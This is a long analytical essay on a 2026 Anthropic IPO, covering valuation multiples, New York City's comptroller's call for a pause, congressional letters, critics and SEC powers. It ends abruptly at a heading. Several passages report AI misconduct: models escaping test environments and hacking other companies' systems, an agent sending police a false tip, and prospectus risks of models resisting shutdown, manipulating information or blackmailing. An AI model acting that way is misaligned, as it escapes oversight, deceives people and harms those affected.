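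In May, private investors had paid a little over twenty times annualized revenue. The lower October figure of $1.5 trillion would have kept Anthropic at about the same multiple, so it was not very harsh. At $2 trillion, buyers would have paid almost 50% more for each dollar of revenue than in May, although the company was growing more slowly. Using Sacra's higher estimate of $80 billion for annualized revenue at the end of October, the multiples fall to 25 at $2 trillion and just under 19 at $1.5 trillion. On that basis, $1.5 trillion looks slightly cheap compared with the May price, and $2 trillion still looks expensive.

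The existing investors were in effect asking new shareholders to pay in November for revenue Anthropic had not yet earned. Investors often do this with fast-growing companies, but they are less willing to after a disappointing quarter.

### How much revenue a buyer would need

To judge whether a price is too high, a buyer has to consider what the shares might sell for later, because the multiple alone is not enough. An investor who wants to earn 10% a year for five years needs the investment to grow to 1.61 times its starting value (1.1⁵). A company bought at $2 trillion must therefore be worth $3.22 trillion after five years, and one bought at $1.5 trillion must be worth $2.42 trillion.

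By then Anthropic would be larger and growing more slowly, so buyers would pay less per dollar of revenue. If they paid 8 times annual revenue, Anthropic would need revenue of about $400 billion or $300 billion a year. That would still be a generous price, equal to 32 times profit if a quarter of revenue were profit after tax. The table also shows the result at 12 times revenue.

| | Bought at $2 trillion | Bought at $1.5 trillion |
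|---|---|---|
| Value needed after five years | $3.22 trillion | $2.42 trillion |
| Revenue needed at 8 times | $403 billion | $302 billion |
| Growth needed each year | 43% | 35% |
| Revenue needed at 12 times | $268 billion | $201 billion |
| Growth needed each year | 32% | 25% |

These figures do not include the effect of new shares. Anthropic pays its staff partly in shares, and if the total number of shares rose by 2% a year, the revenue needed would be about 10% higher in every case.

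Cutting the price from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion lowers the revenue needed by a quarter, while assuming that investors in 2031 will pay 12 times revenue instead of 8 lowers it by a third. A buyer's guess about that multiple therefore matters more than the $500 billion price difference people were arguing about in October.

The task looks easier if Anthropic meets the 2028 forecast of $195 billion in revenue, so most of the risk is in whether it does. Again assuming a valuation of 8 times revenue, it would then have to grow by roughly 25% a year to satisfy someone who bought at $2 trillion, or 15% a year for someone who bought at $1.5 trillion.

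### Historical comparisons

Shao asked several analysts about the offering after the third-quarter accounts came out, and most were doubtful. The historical evidence came from Jay Ritter, director of the IPO Initiative at the University of Florida, who studied 4,110 US offerings from 1980 to 2024 and found only 14 that valued the company at more than 40 times its revenue over the previous year. On average, those 14 did worse than the wider market.

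Anthropic took in about $35.3 billion over the four quarters to September, so it would join that group at any valuation above $1.41 trillion. Its multiple would be 43 at $1.5 trillion and 57 at $2 trillion. These are about twice the multiples of 22 and 30 above because they are based on the past year's actual revenue, which is badly out of date for a company that has grown this quickly. That total includes a quarter in which Anthropic took in only $2 billion.

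That weakens the comparison, because a company can sell for 40 times its revenue either because it is growing very fast or because it has hardly any revenue. Fourteen cases are too few to judge each kind separately. Still, buyers who paid such prices have tended to expect too much, which is a reason for caution.

Ritter also estimated that Anthropic would need a path to at least $100 billion a year in after-tax profit to justify a valuation of more than $1.4 trillion. At a 25% profit margin, that would require $400 billion in annual revenue. Only a handful of companies, including Alphabet, Nvidia, Apple and Microsoft, have ever made that much profit in a year. Required profit is a more useful test than the sales multiple because it does not depend on how quickly Anthropic grew last year.

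The investment research firm New Constructs was much harsher in October. It calculated that a $2 trillion valuation would require profits twice Nvidia's by 2035, and said that Anthropic might be worth $144 billion, according to Dina (2026), in *‘Most ridiculous IPO of 2026’*. The first calculation is worth taking seriously, but the second is hard to accept unless Anthropic's spending commitments are a great burden. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so a value of $144 billion leaves only $12 billion for a business that had just taken in $17 billion in three months. The firm made its estimate ten days before the public prospectus appeared.

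Damodaran used a very different method but valued Anthropic at $1.48 trillion, close to the doubters' price, as the Chinese finance site 金融界 reported in *“幼儿园小朋友”要冲万亿营收？* (2026). Even this lower price depended on revenue approaching $1 trillion by 2036 with an operating margin of more than 27%, which most companies could never achieve. Starting from the third-quarter pace, Anthropic would have to increase revenue by about 31% a year for a decade. Damodaran's 2036 revenue estimates ranged from $200 billion in the worst case to $1.5 trillion in the best.

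In *Anthropic at $1.4 Trillion?*, the finance academic Phalippou (2026) argues that the inputs to such valuations matter far more than the mathematics, and doubts that anyone producing trillion-dollar figures knows what the AI industry will look like in five years. The gap between those two cases supports this complaint, which applies to sceptical valuations as much as to optimistic ones.

### The case that 45% is still very fast

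Anthropic's growth had slowed to 45% in a quarter, which was still faster than almost any other large company's. A company that kept up that rate would be 4.4 times larger in a year. An investor who buys at a $2 trillion valuation needs growth of about 43% a year, less than Anthropic achieved in that one quarter.

Some of the experts Shao consulted were also less worried about costs. Campbell Hutcheson of the research group Epoch AI argued that paying a high price for computing can be rational because revenue often goes to whoever reaches a new capability first, as happened with ChatGPT and Claude Code. Tomasz Tunguz of the investment firm Theory Ventures expected computing costs to squeeze margins but put Anthropic's gross margin at a healthy 85%. That figure counts only the cost of serving customers, not the much larger cost of research and training. By that measure, existing models are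 profitable to run, but Anthropic cannot stop building new ones without falling behind.

Nobody expected growth of 45% a quarter to continue for long, so the disagreement over price is largely about how quickly growth will slow. If each quarter's growth rate were a fifth lower than the last (45%, then 36%, 29%, 23% and so on), annualized revenue would be about $340 billion after five years. At 8 times revenue, the company would be worth about $2.7 trillion, which would be an adequate return for someone who bought at $1.5 trillion but not for someone who bought at $2 trillion.

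Small changes in this assumption have large effects. If the growth rate falls by only 15% each quarter, revenue reaches about $620 billion and both buyers do very well. If it falls by 25% each quarter, revenue reaches about $230 billion and both miss their target. Anthropic's growth rate fell by more than two-thirds between the second and third quarters of 2026. One such drop does not ruin the case for $2 trillion, but a second soon afterwards probably would.

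Investors would have little time to see new results before placing their orders. The amended filing of 2 November left a blank for annualized revenue at the end of October, Rijo notes, so they could expect one more figure by then. Anthropic would not have fourth-quarter results until after the shares had begun trading.

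## Why New York City's comptroller asked for a pause

Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, thought Anthropic should not sell its shares yet at any price. His letter to Dario Amodei became public on 15 October, the same day Reuters reported that investors were weighing a lower price for the shares.

### What Levine asked for

According to Wallstreetcn, Levine told CNBC that Anthropic should pause its IPO until it had fully and transparently answered concerns it had raised itself about AI safety, governance and development. He wrote that the company should focus on resolving those risks instead of proceeding with the sale. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* lists the pace of development among his concerns.

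The comptroller asked for the pause less than four weeks before Anthropic's road show might begin. Bloomberg had already reported, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal, that the company aimed to list in mid-November and might start the road show in the week of 9 November.

Eastmoney's *纽约市审计长要求Anthropic推迟IPO 直到AI风险得到更好控制* (2026) gives the fullest press account of the letter. It reports that Levine pointed to growing worry about AI safeguards and reminded Amodei of his own call for the whole industry to slow its work on the most advanced models. Levine argued that the same caution should apply to the timing of the IPO. The news agency AFP also mentioned Amodei's call in its summary of the letter, published in Digital Journal's *New York City pension fund asks Anthropic to delay IPO* (2026).

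Some of the money from the IPO would pay for training new models. Amodei could reply that selling shares is not the same as training a model, and that he had asked every developer to slow down, not Anthropic alone. He would still need to explain why he is raising money to train models while he wants the industry to slow down.

Levine's concerns included people losing control of AI and misusing AI tools, according to the Chinese news outlet Jiemian (2026). Anthropic had written at length about loss of control in its draft prospectus. Eastmoney counts about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main text, compared with 48 pages describing the business. The risks included models that might resist being shut down, hide or manipulate information, or do something resembling blackmail.

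Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a long list is weak evidence that any one risk is likely. Still, few companies have to warn shareholders that their product might try to blackmail someone. Levine could also point to Amodei's call for a slowdown, which the law did not require.

It is less clear what would have satisfied Levine, because no press account of the letter mentions a deadline, a test, or anyone who would judge whether Anthropic had passed. If he wanted Anthropic to remove the danger of losing control of AI, the pause could have lasted for years, since nobody yet knows how to do that. But Anthropic could have explained its safeguards and changed its governance within a few months. Jiemian reports that Levine wanted the company to prioritize governance that matched the risks, which suggests he had something closer to the shorter task in mind. Anthropic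 opened talks with him after the letter, according to La República's *Anthropic inicia conversaciones con el Contralor de Nueva York* (2026).

### What the comptroller can and cannot do

Levine oversees pension funds for city workers, teachers, police officers and firefighters. The funds provide retirement benefits to more than 750,000 people and held $330 billion at the end of August, Eastmoney reports.

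Each of the five funds has its own board of trustees, which includes representatives of the unions and the city government. The boards decide how to divide the money between shares, bonds and other investments. The comptroller's office advises them, carries out their decisions and looks after the assets. Levine can write to a chief executive on his own authority, but he needs the boards' agreement to change what the funds own.

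A shareholder proposal at Starbucks shows how Levine's position differs from that of Thomas DiNapoli, the New York State comptroller. The New York City Comptroller's office said in its announcement that DiNapoli filed the proposal as trustee of the state's pension fund, and that Levine filed it "on behalf of four of the New York City pension funds". DiNapoli is the state fund's only trustee and can decide for it alone. Digital Journal's headline therefore goes slightly too far in attributing the request made to Anthropic to a "pension fund". The letter was Levine's, and it did not commit any of the boards to avoiding the shares.

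The comptroller had no power to stop the IPO and little influence as an investor. The funds had about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic through private markets, which was 0.002% of their assets, or roughly $9 per member.

A refusal to buy would not have hurt Anthropic much. If the boards had planned to invest 1% of their assets in the IPO, backing out would have removed $3.3 billion of demand, less than 5% of an offering of $75 billion or more. So Levine had to rely on publicity and on the chance that other large investors would agree with him.

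### The May report on AI and the city's finances

Levine had been preparing for trouble from AI for months. On 21 May his office published *AI and New York City's Fiscal Future* (2026), which describes five ways AI could affect the city and gives a probability for each. The office adapted scenarios from the research firm Moody's Analytics and added one with heavier losses of white-collar jobs.

| Scenario | What happens | Probability |
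|---|---|---|
| AI-Empowered Economy | Productivity rises with little disruption | 35% |
| AI Falls Flat | The investment boom fizzles and markets retreat | 25% |
| Job Replacement | AI replaces jobs quickly and unemployment rises | 20% |
| Productivity Boon | Growth and wages rise faster | 15% |
| AI Shockwave | White-collar workers lose jobs faster than they can find new ones | 5% |

Three of these are bad for the city, and their probabilities add up to 50%. Levine mainly proposed that the city save more. It expected to have $7.2 billion in its two main reserves, or 8.5% of a year's tax revenue. He wanted the rainy day fund alone to reach 16%, or about $13.6 billion.

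The report also contains early versions of the October letter's arguments. It noted that the pension funds had money "across every level of the AI economic stack" and listed AI "going rogue" among serious risks. It included commitments to prepare the pension system for market turbulence caused by AI and to use the city's power as a shareholder to make companies adopt responsible AI policies. In October, Levine tried to do both with Anthropic.

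However, none of the five scenarios involves an AI system causing a catastrophe, which is what Levine warned Anthropic about. In each of the bad scenarios, either AI disappoints investors or it works so well that people lose their jobs. His office's forecast therefore does not estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, and the office had not published an estimate of how much the pension funds might lose from one.

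In May, Levine seemed more worried about a crash. He told reporters that Wall Street was doing well partly because it was financing the AI boom, and asked "what happens if that bubble bursts?", according to City & State's *Levine* (2026). That worry gave him a reason to be careful about asking for a pause. Investors thought the near-term prospects of AI shares depended largely on Anthropic's sale, so a sudden postponement might have caused the kind of fall he wanted to protect pensions from.

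The city also benefits when Anthropic does well. The city's tax revenue depends heavily on finance, and the comptroller's office cited an expected Anthropic lease at 330 Hudson Street as a sign of growing demand for Manhattan offices.

### The argument from pension risk

Levine's case, put together from the letter and his office's remarks to the press, goes roughly like this:

1. Anthropic's technology could cause a catastrophic incident.
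2. If that happened after the listing, the share price would fall sharply.
3. The city's pension funds would own shares by then, so they would lose money.
4. A pause would allow Anthropic to reduce the danger first.
5. Anthropic should therefore pause its IPO.

According to Jiemian, Levine warned that a catastrophic safety incident after the listing could cause the share price to fall sharply. His spokesperson explained how the pension funds would come to own the shares. The case for a pause depends on the claim that it would reduce the danger, which is the least supported part of the argument.

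#### Would an incident hit the shares?

Eastmoney mentions two smaller, earlier incidents as background to the letter. In July an OpenAI model broke out of an isolated test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. In September an AI agent made by Anthropic sent US police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Neither incident stopped Anthropic from preparing to list, so investors evidently tolerate some misbehaviour.

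After a catastrophe, customers might leave Anthropic and victims might sue, but the US government could do the quickest damage. In June the government restricted foreign access to Claude Fable 5 because of what users might do with the model. It would probably do at least as much after an actual disaster.

Shares that might fall in price are not necessarily a bad investment, because the price may already reflect that risk. Suppose a share would be worth $100 if nothing went wrong, but there is a 5% chance of a disaster that makes it worthless. A fair price is $95. A fund that makes many such investments at $95 will lose everything on a few but break even on average. If it pays $100, it will lose money on average. Levine's argument therefore works only if buyers underestimate the danger.

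The doubts investors expressed in October had little to do with safety. But it is hard to tell from outside whether investors had ignored the danger or allowed for it long before.

Levine's argument also depends on the size of the incident, and is strongest for incidents of middling size. If an incident ruined Anthropic but not the rest of the economy, a pension fund would be better off without the shares. If it brought down the whole stock market, a fund with a third of a trillion dollars would lose heavily whether or not it owned any Anthropic shares. After the kind of disaster that Anthropic calls existential, pensions would not be anyone's concern.

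#### Would the pension funds have to buy?

Part of the city's pension money tracks the Russell 3000, an index of about 3,000 of the largest US companies. A fund that tracks an index buys a company's shares when the company joins it. Levine's spokesperson said the pension funds would automatically become long-term investors in Anthropic once it entered index funds, Eastmoney reports.

FTSE Russell, which runs the Russell indexes, planned to add Anthropic at the close of trading on 11 December, about three weeks after its first trade, according to Stan (2026) in *US state officials ask Nasdaq to delay Anthropic's index entry*. Nasdaq planned to add it to the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December. Both had recently changed their rules so that very large companies could enter soon after an IPO. The S&P 500, by contrast, has a 12-month wait, as Sorkin explained in June in *Anthropic's Call for A.I. Nonproliferation*.

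The amounts would be small at first, because the Russell indexes count only shares that the public can trade. To illustrate with round numbers, suppose the city's funds have $80 billion in the Russell 3000, the other companies in the index have $70 trillion of tradable shares, and Anthropic is worth $2 trillion.

| | 5% of Anthropic's shares tradable | 50% tradable |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's weight in the index | 0.14% | 1.4% |
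| City funds' holding | $114 million | $1.1 billion |
| Loss if the share price halves | $57 million | $563 million |
| Loss as a share of $330 billion | 0.02% | 0.17% |

Even in the first column, the holding is about 16 times the $7 million the city had in October, so the spokesperson was right that the listing would greatly increase it. The holding would keep growing as founders, staff and early backers became free to sell. But the pension funds could absorb any of the losses in the table. If a serious incident cut the value of all US shares by 10%, the same $80 billion would shrink by $8 billion, about 14 times the larger loss in the table, and nearly all of that decline would happen even if Anthropic had never listed.

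The funds also had more at stake in October than $7 million. Anthropic's two big backers, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company), are in the Russell 3000, so a disaster at Anthropic would also have hurt the city's pensions through their shares.

"Automatically" is also a bit strong. An index fund has to follow its index, but a pension board can choose another index or ask its managers to leave a company out. Some of the city's boards have already done this with fossil fuel companies. Leaving out Anthropic would mean missing the gains if it did well, and trustees' legal duty to members makes such decisions difficult. Still, Levine could have proposed this to the boards without Anthropic's agreement.

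On 7 December, the comptroller joined financial officials from five states in asking FTSE Russell to wait before adding Anthropic to its indexes, Stan reports. The officials argued that fast entry can make index funds buy volatile shares before investors have had time to judge the company. If the worry is that pension funds will buy without deciding to, delaying index entry is a better remedy than pausing the IPO, because willing investors can still buy the shares and index fund managers can see how they trade first.

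If the shares fell, taxpayers would probably bear the loss rather than pensioners. New York's constitution protects public employees' pensions, so when the investments do badly the city has to pay more into the funds, usually over several years. A bad enough fall could strain the city's budget during the recession that Levine's office wanted larger reserves for.

#### Would a pause make anyone safer?

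Postponing a share sale does not stop a company from training AI models. Anthropic had enough cash to wait a few months, so the delay Levine requested seemed unlikely to do it much harm. But that cash also meant that waiting would not have slowed the business much, so a disaster would have been about as likely during the pause as without one.

The pause would mainly have changed who was exposed to the loss. Without a listing, Anthropic's shares stay with its founders, staff, private funds and corporate partners. Many of these investors know the company well and chose the risk, which is a fair reason to prefer that they bear it.

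But some of the money in private funds also belongs to public employees. Hornstein reports in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds* that some of the biggest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's success. Unlisted shares are hard to sell, so a plan that already has an interest in Anthropic can reduce its risk more easily after a listing. Levine's pause would have protected pension funds that had not yet invested, but delayed the chance to sell for those that had. Both effects applied to the city's own funds, though their existing stake was tiny.

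Levine's best reply is that the pause was conditional, so if Anthropic wanted to list badly enough, it would do the safety and governance work first. But Levine could only ask for this, and unlike a regulator, he could not keep Anthropic off the market if it chose to list without doing the work.

#### Would a listing bring more disclosure?

US law requires a listed company to publish accounts every quarter, have its annual accounts audited and report major events promptly. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them. A private company has far fewer of these duties, so someone who wants Anthropic to be open about its risks has a reason to want it listed.

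Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October, eleven days after Levine's letter became public. If it had dropped its plans as soon as the letter came out, the public would have had to wait longer for the accounts and the risk factors. A company can publish a prospectus and then delay selling shares. Levine could have asked for that, which would have fitted his demand for transparency.

However, the rules require a company to disclose only what matters to the value of its shares, which is not always what matters for safety. If an AI system tried to escape from a test and failed, at no cost to the company, shareholders might never hear about it. A listing would add much financial information, but not necessarily what Levine needed to judge the danger of a catastrophe.

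Levine had a good reason to ask before the listing. Investors have the most influence while a company is still trying to persuade them to buy, and Anthropic's investors would have little afterwards because the founders were to keep control of most shareholder votes. Levine objected to shareholders' weak rights in a further warning on 2 November, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan.

He had tried the same approach with SpaceX. In May he and the heads of two other large public pension funds wrote to the company about its planned governance, according to the New York City Comptroller's *NYC Comptroller Levine, State Comptroller DiNapoli, and CalPERS CEO Marcie Frost* (2026). Together they represented more than $1 trillion in assets. SpaceX went public the following month.

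## What other politicians and critics asked for

Levine seems to be the only official who asked Anthropic to delay its IPO. Several members of Congress also wrote to the company that month, but they wanted answers, incident reports or, in one case, less alarming talk about AI. The calls to stop the sale altogether came from outside government.

| Who | Date in 2026 | What they wanted | Against listing in November? |
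|---|---|---|---|
| Senator Bernie Moreno | 5 October | Less alarming talk about AI | No |
| Mark Levine | Public on 15 October | A pause until Anthropic had dealt with its own stated concerns | Yes |
| Senator Elizabeth Warren | 27 October | Answers about safety and finances before the listing | Only if it came before the answers |
| Representatives Frank Pallone, Zoe Lofgren and Jamie Raskin | 27 October | Reports of AI incidents from five companies | No |
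| Matt Scherer, a critic of AI companies' finances | 2 November | An SEC decision to block the IPO | Yes |
| Petitioners | Reported on 18 November | Recognition that the IPO was not worth the risk to lives | Yes |

Some politicians wanted to slow down or control AI itself. In August Senator Bernie Sanders told the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta to pause development, according to The Next Web. He was demanding much more than Levine, since a company can postpone a listing and keep training models. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported in June that Sanders had also proposed a public fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. The public would then own far more of Anthropic than it does through pension funds, and bear far more of any loss.

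Other politicians made proposals that did not depend on whether Anthropic's shares traded on an exchange. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called in September for an international treaty on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. City AM reported that Jones mentioned fears about "the end of humanity" and suspicions of "marketing hype" before AI companies sold shares, and argued that governments should act in either case. In the United States, leading Democrats called for new restrictions on AI six days after Anthropic began trading, in response to reports of safety alarms inside the top AI companies, according to *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026).

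### Elizabeth Warren's questions

Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. She wrote to Dario Amodei on 27 October, the day after Anthropic published its prospectus, and gave him until 3 November to answer. According to the Chinese technology site DoNews, she asked whether Anthropic's safety controls matched the abilities of its models, and how the money from the IPO would affect the risks. She also asked about spending commitments it could not cancel, and about its dealings with the large technology companies that invest in it and sell it computing power.

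She wanted the answers before the listing. This was a weaker demand than Levine's, because Anthropic could have explained its risks by her deadline and still listed on 19 November.

Her most useful question was how much of Anthropic's revenue growth came from customers with no investment or financing ties to the company. For example, a cloud company might invest $10 billion in an AI developer, which then spends $8 billion of it on the cloud company's computers. If the cloud company also buys $2 billion of AI services for its own staff, both companies report higher sales, although no outside customer has spent anything. An investor who sees only the developer's $2 billion of revenue might overestimate demand for its product.

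According to Anthropic's filings, its revenue rose from about $2.6 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to about $33.3 billion in the same period of 2026. The five largest customers accounted for just under a quarter of the 2026 total, or about $8 billion. Even if all five had investment or supply ties to Anthropic, at least about $22 billion of the $31 billion increase came from other customers.

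That estimate depends on whom Anthropic counts as a customer. Nearly half of its revenue comes through the marketplaces of three cloud companies. If it counted those companies as customers, at least one would have supplied more than 10% of revenue, but Anthropic reported that no customer did. It must therefore be counting the businesses that buy Claude through the marketplaces. Some smaller customers may also have ties to Anthropic, such as a shared investor, so the figures do not settle Warren's question. But they make it unlikely that circular deals account for most of the growth.

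#### Whether Anthropic replied

The Senate Banking Committee's *Minority Press Releases*, which lists announcements by the committee's Democrats, includes Warren's letter but no announcement of a reply up to late November. This is weak evidence that Anthropic ignored her, because companies often answer such letters privately and a senator may not publicise an unhelpful reply.

Anthropic publicly answered one of her questions on 2 November, the day before her deadline, when it disclosed the total of its spending commitments in an amended prospectus. The company was preparing new accounts anyway, so the timing does not show that it was responding to her.

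If Anthropic replied to Warren, the reply did not satisfy her. In October, Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns* (2026) reported her warning that the company could leave "Americans Holding the Bag". On the first day of trading, Warren and other critics said the IPO brought risks to the global financial system, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* (2026).

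#### Risks to the financial system

Warren had worried about AI borrowing well before the prospectus. In June she and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the AI Bubble Transparency Act. The bill would direct the Office of Financial Research, part of the US Treasury, to collect data on financial companies' exposure to AI, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Ahead of Committee Hearing on AI and the American Dream* (2026). The senators said AI companies increasingly relied on "shadowy forms of debt" to pay for data centres.

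The bill is better suited than the letter to the worry about the financial system. Anthropic can disclose what it owes its suppliers, but it probably does not know how much banks and insurers have lent to those suppliers, or how much these lenders would lose if several AI companies cut their spending at once. A regulator could add up those exposures, while Anthropic's prospectus covers only one part of the total, though probably a large one.

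### The House request for incident reports

Pallone, Lofgren and Raskin are the senior Democrats on the House committees for energy and commerce, science, and the judiciary. They wrote to five AI companies, including Anthropic, about cases in which people had lost control of a model or its safeguards had been bypassed. DoNews reports that they asked for a list of known incidents by 11 November and for notice of any later incident within 48 hours, or within 24 hours if it involved critical infrastructure. DoNews dates the letter to 27 October, and Targeted News Service distributed Pallone's press release about it two days later.

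The request followed a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped from security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July that the agents had hacked into other companies' systems, according to Reuters' *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* (2026). In August, a group of House Democrats asked both companies to explain how this had happened. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar, lawmakers seeking hearings counted three incidents at Anthropic and said the company had "failed to detect these attacks for months".

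That delay is a problem for the 48-hour rule if the 48 hours start when a company discovers an incident. A company that takes three months to notice one could report it two days later and still comply. Requiring companies to monitor tests properly would matter at least as much as setting a deadline for reporting what they find.

Even so, Congress would learn from regular reports about failed escapes that a listed company might not have to disclose. The House request also covered companies that had no plans to list. For someone mainly worried about losing control of AI, the request was a more direct remedy than pausing one company's IPO.

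However, the request had little force. The three representatives belonged to the minority party, so they needed Republican help to order Anthropic to hand over documents or to call its executives to a hearing. The Next Web reported in August that Congress had already sent the AI companies several letters about safety without holding a hearing, issuing a subpoena (a legal order to testify or hand over documents) or making a rule.

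### Bernie Moreno's objection to alarm

Moreno, a Republican senator from Ohio, wrote to Amodei on 5 October, before the investor day and Levine's letter. *'Panic-inducing'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno accused Amodei of an "alarmist approach" and did not understand how Anthropic could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning them that its product might lead to their extinction.

In his letter, Moreno quoted several people connected with the company. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic in September, said AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher there, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to the letter, Amodei had given a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

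Moreno also wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of about 42 times revenue, or close to $2 trillion. Those figures imply revenue of about $48 billion, roughly the annualized figure Anthropic had given in May. The multiple was about 30 based on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, which investors saw nine days after he wrote.

Levine saw the same conflict between selling shares and warning of disaster, and asked for a pause. Moreno instead wanted Amodei to say more about how AI could improve people's lives, strengthen national security and defend against AI attacks. He added that managing the risks did not require a pause in development, according to 李's Wallstreetcn article *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策*. He therefore was not among the officials who wanted a delay.

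Anthropic could not simply do as he asked. US law requires a company selling shares to tell buyers what could seriously harm it. If its chief executive believes there is a one in four chance of disaster and the prospectus does not mention it, buyers who later lose money have a strong case in court. US rules also restrict promotional statements by a company preparing an IPO, so Amodei had less freedom than usual to promote Anthropic's products. The October prospectus kept the warning about existential risks.

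Moreno had a better point when he complained that the warnings did not tell Americans how the technology could protect them. An investor who reads that a model might resist being shut down will want to know what the company does to prevent it. A clear account of Anthropic's safeguards might have satisfied Moreno on this point and met part of Levine's request.

### Calls to stop the sale

Scherer made the most detailed case against the IPO. In *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*, Scherer (2026) argued that Anthropic had promised to spend more than it was likely to earn, and that if it went public, much of the loss would fall on workers, small investors and retirees. He also co-wrote *Brace for Impact*, an October 2026 report with Maya Jenkins about what might happen if AI investment collapses.

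Scherer began with at least $582 billion that Anthropic owed to Amazon, AMD, Broadcom, Google and Microsoft under contracts it could not cancel. These commitments do not appear as debts on its balance sheet, but he said they were debts in practice because Anthropic had to pay whether or not it could afford to. He compared them with Anthropic's $96 billion of cash. That figure seems to leave out short-term investments; with those included, the total was about $132 billion.

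To pay, Anthropic would need revenue to keep growing very fast. Scherer gave four reasons to doubt that it could:

- Businesses and consumers may not pay enough for AI. One survey he cited found that the share of Americans using AI at work fell from 46% to 33% between the summers of 2025 and 2026.
- Competing models are so similar that no company can easily raise its prices.
- Running AI models costs so much that a company cannot cut its prices without heavy losses.
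- Supply shortages and local opposition to data centres raise costs and delay revenue.

The comparison with debt is partly fair. A company that can't make a required payment is in trouble, whether or not the payment is classed as debt. But Anthropic gets computing power for these payments and can use it to serve customers, whereas repaying an old loan brings a borrower nothing new.

Scherer's argument about demand is less convincing. He wrote that growth had "slowed to a crawl" over the summer, although third-quarter revenue was 47% higher than second-quarter revenue. Growth during the summer was probably slower, but even the pace Sacra estimates for July to October would more than double revenue in a year.

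The survey of workers is also a poor guide to Anthropic's sales. The company earns much of its money from businesses that use Claude heavily, for example to write software. If a third of workers stopped using AI for occasional emails while programmers used it ten times as much, the share of workers using it would fall, but revenue could still rise. The rapid rise in the number of large customers is better evidence about the people who pay Anthropic.

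His worry about competition is harder to answer, because if rivals forced Anthropic to cut prices, its bills would stay the same.

Blocking the IPO would not have cancelled the contracts either. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity.”* (2026). That is more than the roughly $71 billion of commitments due in the first twelve months. Without the sale, Anthropic would have had less money to pay its suppliers, so they and their lenders would have borne more of any eventual loss. Scherer's best answer would be that a company with less money signs fewer new contracts. In that case, blocking the sale in November might have made a later collapse smaller, even if it also made a collapse at Anthropic more likely.

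The petitioners objected on different grounds. On 18 November, the day before trading began, Combs (2026) reported their view in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*. Protest messages appeared outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. Critics accused the company of retreating from its promises about regulation.

A letter that Warren and Blumenthal sent to the Trump administration in early October gives that accusation some support. As 李 reports, the senators described a May draft that would have given the government 60 days to evaluate each advanced model and the power to block its release. Citing press reports, they wrote that the administration made the scheme voluntary after executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI objected. A company can object to one draft and still want regulation, so it matters what Anthropic disliked about the plan.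 But the reported objection is somewhat at odds with Anthropic's reputation for welcoming outside checks.

### What the SEC can do

Anthropic said in June that it would be able to list "after the SEC completes its review", according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic prepares to sell stock to the public*. The Securities Act of 1933, the main law on share offerings, mostly gives the SEC power over what a company tells buyers. This is narrower than the power to refuse a licence to a dangerous or overpriced company.

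Some US states used to go further and judge whether an offering was fair. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's IPO because it thought them too risky. The shares were risky, but residents lost the chance to invest at the offering price in what became one of the world's most valuable companies. Since 1996, federal law has stopped states from blocking offerings that will trade on a major national exchange. New York State therefore could not have stopped its residents from buying Anthropic's shares, even if its officials had agreed with Levine.

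The SEC has three main ways to delay or interrupt an IPO under the 1933 law.

| Power | When the SEC can use it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Decline to bring forward the date on which a filing takes effect | It has concerns about the information given, investor protection or the public interest | The company satisfies the SEC or waits out the legal period |
| Order refusing to let a filing take effect | The filing is clearly incomplete or inaccurate on an important point | The company corrects it |
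| Stop order, which suspends a filing even after it has taken effect | The filing contains an important false statement or leaves out an important fact | The company corrects it |

Before issuing either kind of order, the SEC must notify the company and give it a chance to be heard. Both kinds last only until the company fixes its filing, so even a successful challenge would normally have postponed Anthropic's IPO instead of ending it. A separate law lets the SEC suspend trading in a share for up to ten business days as an emergency measure.

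#### The power over timing

The first power gives the SEC the most freedom. By law, a filing takes effect 20 days after the company submits it, and an amendment usually restarts the 20 days. Most companies give up this automatic date and ask the SEC to set an earlier one once its staff have no more questions. Anthropic amended its prospectus on 10 November, so the automatic date could not have come before 30 November. Its shares could trade on 19 November only because the SEC agreed to an earlier date.

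The law requires the SEC to consider the public interest, the protection of investors and the quality of the information when it decides whether to approve an early effective date. In 2012 its staff indicated that they would not approve one for the investment firm Carlyle, which planned a clause requiring future shareholders to give up their right to sue in court, and Carlyle dropped it. Carlyle had disclosed the clause, so the staff were objecting to the clause itself.

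This is the best legal route for someone who wants the SEC to consider more than disclosure, but it is limited because a company that cannot get an early date can stop amending its filing and wait 20 days. Several did so during the US government shutdown of late 2025, when the SEC had few staff at work. Waiting is riskier if the staff still have serious objections, because they can seek a stop order.

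The SEC had also moved away from the Carlyle approach. In September 2025 it announced that such clauses would no longer affect its timing decisions, and that it would focus on whether companies disclosed them properly. In November 2026 Warren and Senator Chris Van Hollen urged it to abandon what they called a "deregulatory IPO agenda", according to the Senate Banking Committee's list of press releases. The commission was trying to make listings easier, so it was unlikely to use its widest power to stop the biggest one ever.

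### Whether Scherer's reasons were enough

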